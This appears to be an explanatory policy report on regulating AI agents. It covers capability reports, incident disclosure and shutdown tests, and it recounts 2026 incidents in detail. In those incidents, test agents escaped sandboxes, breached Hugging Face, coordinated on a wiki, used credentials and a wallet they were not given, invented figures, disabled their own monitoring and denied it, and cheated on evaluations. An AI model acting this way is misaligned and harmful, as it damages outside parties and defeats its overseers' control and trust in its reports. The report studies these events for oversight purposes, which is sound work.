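# Evidence for public oversight of AI agents: capability reports, incident disclosure and tests of containment claims

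## What does a regulator need to know about an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The model is a trained program that generates text, code or other output. The tools might be a web browser, an email account, a payment card or control of a whole computer, and they let the model's output affect things outside the conversation. Public oversight means that regulators and other authorities write the rules for agents, decide where they may operate, and step in when one fails.

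The matter became urgent in 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing, about half of them reaching an outside party, according to a count by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* In September, Meta also released Muse, a personal agent for the general public, which soon had over four million users, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

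### From a chatbot to a deployed agent

An employee who has to meet a client in Lisbon might ask a chatbot which flights would suit. The chatbot returns a list, which she can check for mistakes before she books anything. Suppose instead that her employer gives her an agent with access to her calendar, her inbox, a booking site and the company card. She types a single instruction to arrange the Lisbon trip for under 900 euros. The agent reads the calendar, picks a fare, enters her passport number, pays, reserves a hotel and emails the client her arrival time. If it took the meeting date from an outdated invitation, the company now has a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, and the hotel booking and the email to the client are wrong too.

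Delegated execution means the actions an agent carries out on someone's behalf without approval of each step. SCL's *When AI Acts* uses email to show the difference between a tool that drafts a reply for a person to review and an agent that reads the inbox and sends replies itself. A task can also be partly delegated, as when an employer lets an agent search for a product but requires it to ask before paying. Much current use is still limited in this way. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Consumers also seem reluctant to let AI act for them. In one survey cited in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking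 At Agentic Commerce* (2026), 66% trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains why delegation makes supervision harder. A chatbot's overseer has one output to check, but an agent works through many steps with nobody directly involved. During any of them, it may silently delete a file or make an unauthorised payment, and the finished result, such as a travel itinerary, can still look perfectly good.

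No definition of an agent is generally accepted. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, notes that the OECD found around ten competing proposals. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor stresses limited human involvement and the pursuit of goals rather than isolated tasks. In the United States, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines an agent as a system made up of at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. American documents of this period call such a system an "SI agent". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, according to MeriTalk's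 *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so the label does not imply abilities beyond those of humans.

For a regulator, the more useful distinction is between a model and a deployed agent, meaning an agent in use inside a company or by customers, with its tools, permissions and safeguards. The model behind the Lisbon booking might also run in a product that can only search fares. The model's test results would be the same for both products, even though only one of them can spend money. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, gives further reasons why tests before release are an imperfect guide to behaviour in use. Testers work in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use, and the same instruction can produce different behaviour on different runs.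 Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so those models may behave differently once in use.

Containment is the set of limits that keep an agent's actions inside its intended environment and task. For the travel agent, these might be a spending cap, a list of permitted websites and an instruction to write to nobody outside the company except the client. The bank enforces the cap whatever the agent attempts, but the instruction works only if the model follows it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both clear written bounds and technical restrictions on access, and tell organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A containment claim is a statement that an agent cannot act outside set limits, or that someone can stop it if it does.

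### Developer, operator, evaluator and affected party

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is whoever runs the agent and sets its task and limits. On the Lisbon trip, the operator is the employer, which chose the tools, issued the card and set the budget. One company can be both, as when a developer uses agents to work on its own code. An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests an agent it did not build. If the evaluator also runs the agent and sets the limits of the test, it is the operator during the test, and an agent that leaves the test environment has left the evaluator's containment as well as the developer's.

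An affected party is a person or organisation outside the operator whose systems or interests the agent touched. Here the affected parties are the airline, the hotel and the client. None of them agreed to deal with an agent, and they may never learn that they did. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), written by an executive director of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a household example of an agent that opens someone's contacts to send invitations to an event. The agent then uses the personal data of everyone in the address book, though they did not choose the product.

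There are often other companies between an agent's developer and its operator, and the division of control varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, contrasts two of them. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding and can see the context of use. HubSpot, which sells Breeze Agent, controls how the parts work together but may leave design and configuration to its customers, and may see only some of what they do with it. If a regulator asks the wrong company for a record, that company may not have it.

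Four British regulators that coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) discuss responsibility for AI agents in a paper on the technology's future. According to Digital Watch's summary, *The future of agentic AI*, model providers have a role in monitoring and emergency controls, firms that build systems on the models adapt those controls to the setting, and organisations that deploy the systems oversee them in operation. The summary adds that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. This settles who has to comply with the law but leaves open who can explain what happened.

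### Matching decisions to evidence

A regulator may have to decide whether to allow or restrict a use of an agent, whether to order a halt, whom to warn, and what rule to write. Three kinds of evidence can inform these decisions. A capability report gives the regulator a structured account of what a deployed agent can do and under what conditions. An incident report describes what an agent did in a particular failure, whom it affected and how the operator responded. A test of stopping, or shutdown drill, is a planned exercise in which the operator halts running agents and measures how long this takes and any activity that remains.

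| Decision | What the regulator has to find out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or restrict a use | What the agent can do with the tools and permissions it will really have | Capability report |
| Order a halt | Whether the agent is still acting outside its limits, and whether a stop command will work | Incident report together with a test of stopping |
| Warn someone | Which people and systems the agent reached, and when | Incident report |
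| Write a rule | Which failures recur and which safeguards catch them | Many incident reports, read alongside capability reports and stopping tests |

The travel agent's permissions cover what it can buy, whose money it can spend, and when a person has to approve. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA expects financial firms to establish similar facts. They should understand how much autonomy their own systems have and, when a customer's agent approaches them, work out what consents are in place and what the agent may do. The FCA also asks them to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all.

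A capability report goes out of date as the agent changes. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes an assistant that begins by explaining household spending and later recommends credit products, when its provider may need a financial licence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the broader point that EU authorities may receive information that is accurate at the time but misses the agent's most consequential effects. This suggests that permission should apply only to the configuration described in the report, and that regulators should review the permission when the agent gains a new tool or data source or when an approval step is removed.

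British regulators are already in this position with Meta's Muse. On 16 November 2026 the DRCF published a joint letter telling ministers what its four regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". On 24 November the competition regulator confirmed that Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions, and the ICO confirmed that Meta had agreed to monitoring and reporting as the product develops. Legal 500 describes the ICO arrangement as voluntary, so the ICO will depend on Meta's consent for some of the evidence it might later use to restrict Muse.

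A regulator needs to know what happens when an agent is ordered to halt, and a description of its capabilities cannot show this. If the travel agent starts buying the same ticket again and again, the employer can cancel the card, but that does not stop the emails. Stopping halfway can also cause problems, such as a paid flight with no hotel booked. A drill would show beforehand how long a halt takes and what continues afterwards. NIST, NSA and CISA ask for mechanisms to block or terminate agent activity rapidly and, separately, for drills that simulate an incident. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop of more than 400 people warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises the possibility of giving reviewers authority to suspend a system when monitoring reveals serious problems. That authority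 is much less useful if nobody has tested the halt mechanism.

A regulator needs names and times to issue a warning. If an AI agent makes false bookings, the airline wants to know which bookings are false and whether more are coming, and it can act on that information long before anyone has worked out the cause. An incident report delayed until there is a full explanation is therefore a poor basis for a warning, although it may be a better basis for a rule.

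A single failure gives a regulator little basis for making rules. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a body of reports can show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in testing but rarely progress towards harm. He expects insurers, courts and standards bodies to use the same record. The agencies' new category of "control incident", meaning an agent's own significant departure from its operator's limits, at least gives such reports a common heading.

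A regulator should not treat one kind of evidence as a substitute for another. A full capability report does not establish that anyone can stop the agent, and even a successful drill leaves open whether the agent should have had the company card. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a sensible standard for all of this evidence, one that plenty of compliance paperwork would fail. Under it, a document should be faithful, current and usable enough for a competent person or institution to decide when to permit, halt, reverse, escalate or contest an action.

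### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

When a developer hosts its own model, the instructions, the model's outputs and its requests to use tools all pass through the developer's servers. The developer also has the results of tests before release, and can rerun the model to see whether a failure repeats. Other parties see only part of what the agent did. The employer has a card statement and its own system logs, and the airline has a booking that looks like any other. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar describes a similar division for agents hosted by a vendor, where the vendor has the sequence of the agent's actions and the customer has the audit logs of the systems on which it acted. He advises customers to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the receiving system's logs.

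The imbalance is greatest in training and testing, where there may be no customer and the developer or its evaluator holds almost all the records. It is smallest with open models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang write that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and they call for independent incident reporting that extends beyond the leading developers. If someone runs an open model on a private machine, the model's developer may have no record of what the agent did. Even with hosted systems, the developer may not know what a customer connected to the model or what happened after the agent submitted a booking form. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and a participant in their workshops spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring".

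Companies have both legitimate and self-interested reasons to withhold information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing the logs. Companies also have lawsuits to consider, since, as Hoefer observes, a candid report of what failed and when the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. Companies have published little voluntarily. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most of its 30 agents lacked safety evaluations and disclosure mechanisms. CNA reported in September 2026 that developers had no broad legal obligation in the US to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies decide how, when and what to report, apart from narrower duties in some US states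 and the European Union.

This is why disclosure is a public matter rather than a private one between a developer and its customers. The employer can at least negotiate a contractual right to the logs, but the airline and the client have no contract with the developer and cannot request records of an event they do not know about. Only a rule requiring whoever holds the evidence to disclose it will reliably inform them.

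Regulators also need to be able to check what a company discloses, because the report is the company's own account. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes present oversight as mainly retrospective and dependent on information and analysis from the regulated company. It recommends giving reviewers real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, but notes that the expertise to interpret them is scarce. An auditor can ask the bank to confirm an employer's claim that its travel agent never exceeded 900 euros, but the only complete record of whether an agent left its test environment may be the developer's own.

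## What happened in the agent incidents of 2026, and who was told when?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had developed and was testing on its own research systems got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI had records that could identify the intruder, but it took about a week longer to connect them to the attack. Most of the other cases disclosed in 2026 also happened during training or testing, and many became public months later.

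### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep agents off the internet. It also turns off some of the safeguards its products have, to measure the most a model can do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of OpenAI's flagship model, repeated parts of the activity.

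Agents that were stuck on their tasks searched for the answers, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host them. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared findings on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator that examined the agents' behaviour, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), an account of California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that about 700 of them carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face.

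According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data. Outside Hugging Face, they used an account belonging to a customer of a second company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and an application that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Inside OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

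Published dates for the attack disagree. California's complaint, as summarised by Infobae, places the actions between 9 and 16 July, while OpenAI dates the breach to 11 to 13 July. Philipp Dubach, writing on his personal site, used Hugging Face's own reconstruction to date the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the entry into production systems to 11 July. He also added up the daily totals and got 17,613 actions, which explains the rounded figure. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The attack therefore most likely lasted five days, from 9 to 13 July, with the breach of production systems in the last three. The complaint's end date may come from Hugging Face's disclosure, which was published on 16 July.

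Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection to "earlier this week". Since 13 July was a Monday and the company cut access that day, it must have noticed the intrusion within about four days of the first action. By 16 July it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, brought in forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used or who was running it. Its analysts first tried to examine the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log looked like an attack. The analysts finished the work with an open model on their own machines.

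OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Two days later a monitoring alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

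For about a week, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but could not find out by whom. The police had a report of the crime but no suspect. As far as the published record shows, neither company was concealing anything from the other. Hugging Face did not have OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI had not yet checked them for a connection to Hugging Face.

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet.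 According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed and failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face was notified 23 days after the 27 June alert.

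Halting the agents also took OpenAI nine days from the first containment measures. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly after it began investigating the 19 July alert, and on 20 July it blocked the test from running at all. By 23 July it reported that all work involving the responsible family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It then found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

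### DseWiki and the other websites

The next case to become public had started earlier, in late May, when OpenAI agents began using DseWiki to pass one another answers to timed research tasks. DseWiki is a German programming wiki that anyone can edit, and it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The software developer Simon Willison sets out the sequence on his weblog. The agents first posted there on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity grew sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. It dropped to zero on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

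Counts of the activity vary with what is counted. One count attributes 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki and more than 3,700 account names across all the sites involved. An agent can post under several names, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents.

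OpenAI has not stated when it learned of the activity. The best evidence comes from the wiki's own records. SiliconANGLE reports that visits from OpenAI's San Francisco network that looked like human browsing first appeared on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day. The Nightingale Collective, the group of researchers who reconstructed the pages, inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. This inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. If it is right, 75 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and 4 September, when the group published its report and Reuters broke the story.

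OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to stay silent, while the company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The moderator was deleting pages in June, so The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* is wrong that nobody noticed until late August. However, he had no way to tell that the spam came from an AI developer's tests.

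OpenAI said it stayed silent about the wiki posts because it had classed the behaviour as a research matter. The Hugging Face incident was a security breach, so it went through the company's incident process and became public quickly. The wiki posts looked to OpenAI like further examples of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's instructions or intentions), which the company was used to describing in research publications. OpenAI's classification therefore decided whether outsiders heard about a case at all. In early September, OpenAI said it was still notifying parties its agents had affected in less significant ways.

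Governments did not get a complete account either. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Nolan also reports that two members of the US House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

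Once the Reuters story showed people what to look for, volunteers found new sites within hours (Axios, 2026). By 9 September, researchers had counted at least 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached (Nolan, 2026). On 10 September, The Express Tribune (2026) quoted Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, who had identified 18 undisclosed websites that agents used between May and July. The two lists may overlap. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) called the activity "more sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed.

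### What the developers found in their own records

Some cases left no signs that a moderator or security team would recognise, and came to light because developers searched old records of their agents' actions. After July, OpenAI searched its records of past training and testing, including the reasoning its models write as they work. It had also improved its search tools using what it had learned about the Hugging Face breach.

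*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six cases that OpenAI published on 17 September under a new, voluntary reporting framework. In one, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used exposed credentials without authorisation, then invented the figures when it couldn't find them. In another, agents told to use only files on their own computers uploaded files to public websites so that other agents could read them. A third kind of incident involved made-up citations, and the earliest example dated from October 2025. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

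On 20 September, an agent escaped its limits during a training run. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and evaluation of its most advanced models. California alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed on 25 September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways.

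In mid-October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, bringing the total on its disclosure page to 19. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most of the 19 happened in May or June and stayed undiscovered or undisclosed for months. All four new cases happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one that it rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government statistics website that had refused it access. OpenAI has not named the site. In another, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

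The hospital case also shows how such behaviour can pass unnoticed inside a company, because the AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. In the most recent case on the page, from 6 October, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found. On 21 October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covered a further disclosure that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them had later denied it.

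California's complaint includes cases involving Australian government sites, according to Inc. Russia. The delay for Australia's Medicare statistics portal was 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. The complaint alleges at least 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests, of which the company had made 27 public, leaving at least 53 undisclosed to the public. However, Inc. Russia also reports the state's claim that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, some involving employees' personal data. No court has tested these allegations, although the attorney general attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI's own admission.

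Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs, each a single attempt by an agent at a task. It found six problem runs, about one in 23,500, which made up three incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations went back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. In one breach, a harmful software package that a model had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's later disclosures include a fourth breach, 20 visa applications and a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Sending a false tip doesn't involve a break-in, so the police have no security alert showing that an agent sent it.

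### Failures in tests run by outsiders

Outside evaluators sometimes found the problem in their own tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in its cybersecurity testing. Representative Casar's office noted in a letter to OpenAI that both actions involved real external accounts and services and that neither was necessary for the task. AISI ran this test, which consisted of 122 runs, so the limits that failed were its own. It had no commercial reason to withhold the finding. The same letter mentions a separate incident identified by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for OpenAI.

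Google's Gemini and a Meta model also exceeded their limits in tests by an outside firm. Accounts conflict on how long Google took to disclose its case, so the length of the delay is uncertain. In October the Canadian developer Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). That case became public because Cohere, a competitor, tested the model and chose to publish the result.

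### How long disclosure took

The table gives the dates for the main cases, all in 2026. An empty cell means the date is not established. Delays are counted from the first day of the event.

| Incident | Event | Detected, and by whom | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | By 16 July, by Hugging Face (law enforcement) | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 11 days to OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face; 12 days to its public statement |
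| DseWiki (OpenAI agents) | 24 May–2 July | Wiki moderator, 2 June; OpenAI, probably by 21 June | | By 7 September (European Commission) | 4 September, by outside researchers | 103 days to publication |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | | | | | 84 days, to 10 September |
| Hospital bed data, unnamed government site (OpenAI agent) | June | | | | Mid-October, by OpenAI | More than 100 days to publication |
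| Cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI agent) | 26 June | OpenAI, September | | | Mid-October, by OpenAI | About 110 days to publication |
| Escape during training (OpenAI agent) | 20 September | | | | 25 September, by OpenAI | 5 days to publication |
| Three breaches in evaluations (Anthropic agents) | From April | Anthropic, in a review of past runs | | | 30 July, by Anthropic | At least 91 days to publication for the earliest |
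| AISI cybersecurity test (GPT-5.6 Sol agents) | | AISI | | | 4 August, by AISI | |

The column for notice to the affected party is almost empty. OpenAI states that it notified affected organisations, but Hugging Face is the only one in the table whose notification date is public. In most of these cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the people affected had time to protect themselves. The column for governments has only two entries, one of which is there because the victim went to the police.

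Each total combines a delay in detection with a delay in disclosure, and the two have different causes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took ten days from the first action to notice anything, then one more day to tell the victim and another to tell the public. Judging by the June visits, OpenAI found the agents in the DseWiki case within about four weeks, but it didn't tell the public for another eleven. In the cryptocurrency case, it took more than two months to discover the payment and then at least a couple of weeks to publish it. Better monitoring would have shortened the delays in the Hugging Face and cryptocurrency cases, but it would have done little in the DseWiki case, where OpenAI apparently knew about the agents and had no practice of publishing such incidents.

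Outsiders found the activity first in the two best-known cases and in the run of websites found in September. Those agents had left traces on systems that other people maintained or could browse. The wiki's edit history was public, and volunteers could search other sites for similar posts. A download from a statistics website or a payment from a neglected wallet leaves outsiders much less evidence, and the developer's log may be the only way to detect it. The known cases are therefore a minimum, limited to what was visible from outside and what the developers searched for and chose to publish.

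The numbers are a poor basis for identifying trends or ranking developers, partly because a developer that searches thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases fall in May and June, when it was training the model behind the Hugging Face breach. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly. Anthropic's six problem runs can be compared with a total number of runs, but California's figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI has no such total, and the two companies may not have counted the same things.

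### Loss of control, or badly built tests?

Newspapers called these agents "rogue". OpenAI prefers "misalignment", and American agencies use "control incident". The choice of word affects where people look for the fault. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, criticizes the "rogue" account and argues that the test environments failed because people had built them badly. Anthropic partly agrees about its own incidents, which it attributed to weaknesses in a third-party testing environment, according to PYMNTS.

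OpenAI's own report gives this argument a good deal of support. The company had turned off safeguards and given agents some tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents shared the same internal credentials. Staff saw an alert in June and let the run continue. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some settings. A follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office describes improper isolation and flawed security practices at the company, and complains that OpenAI withheld the logs he had asked for.

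The behaviour also doesn't look hostile. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. The agents were looking for test answers, and most already had the one they needed. They kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had got it as well. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. The Express Tribune judged the wiki posts closer in some respects to spam than to hacking.

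The bad-environment argument explains how an agent could get out of a badly built sandbox, but not why the agent continued after noting that it probably should not. While working, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of the task, then weighed this against the goal. In the cryptocurrency case, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the funds were effectively abandoned. The agent that took the hospital data questioned several times whether its actions were ethical. Such written reasoning is an imperfect record of what drives a model, but here it suggests that the models at least represented the limit and then overrode it.

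On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but agents found new ones within two days of the tests resuming. The company treats the breach as a "warning shot", arguing that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. It has an interest in this reading, since a general problem with capable models is less embarrassing than poor security at one firm. When California sued, an OpenAI spokesman said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. The Anthropic cases partly support him, but other firms' failures do not excuse OpenAI's handling of the June alert.

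A third possible cause is training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would make similar cheating more likely later. OpenAI found something similar in its own data. During a training run that contributed to the responsible model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test systems were reinforced and became more frequent. On this account, people caused faults in both the model and the sandbox.

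"Rogue" is a poor word for most of these cases because it suggests an agent that has its own aims and has turned against its developer. The agents were mostly pursuing the task they had been given, by means nobody had approved. The closest to an exception is a version of OpenAI's Astra model, which on 27 occasions during training wrote notes telling its future self not to be subservient to humans. But "loss of control" is accurate whatever the cause, because it describes the operator's position. For several days in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were acting on another company's servers without OpenAI's knowledge. Khlaaf's argument is strongest as a point about responsibility. If people built the test badly, the company that ran it is responsible for the result, and calling the agent rogue makes that easier to forget.

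## What should a report on a deployed agent's capabilities contain?

Most published capability figures are models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. OpenAI's rerun of ExploitGym showed that the same model can behave very differently when its instructions and the software around it change. A score also leaves out the deployed agent's permissions, how long it runs, how many copies run at once and which safeguards are active. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark of computer tasks, tested the same models with control of the screen alone and then with extra tools. Most models completed more tasks in fewer steps with the tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse overall when the researchers removed a step that picked out relevant tools for each task.

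Some of the work people give to agents has no obvious score because there is no single correct answer to mark it against. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, give the example of allocating housing assistance, where an agent would have to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention.

### Elicited and observed capability

Elicited capability is the most a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. They give it good tools, clear instructions and plenty of time, and may switch off its safeguards. Observed capability is what an agent does in ordinary use, where people interrupt it, permissions block it and many tasks are small. A regulator deciding what limits an agent needs should look at elicited capability, because it indicates what could happen if a safeguard failed or a customer misused the product. Observed capability is more useful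 afterwards, for checking whether the limits work and which uses deserve attention.

What an agent can do may differ greatly from what it does in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long each turn of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

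Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The comparison with METR is weak support for this, as the company partly concedes, because METR's figure measures task difficulty in human working time and Anthropic's measures elapsed time. A fast model might finish five hours of human work in ten minutes. The trend is better evidence. The longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, rising smoothly with no jumps when new models came out. At least part of the change probably came from users, who were giving the agent bigger tasks or trusting it more. The use of an agent can therefore grow substantially without a new model, and a regulator who has seen only the usage figures won't know how much more it could grow.

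### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a careful measurement of elicited capability can mislead someone who sees only the number. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and tried to estimate its "50% time horizon". This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the agent can run for 11 hours.

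The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using a method the task forbids, such as finding the expected answer instead of working it out. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
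| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these three figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have completed the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the interval comes to more than five years of full-time work. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

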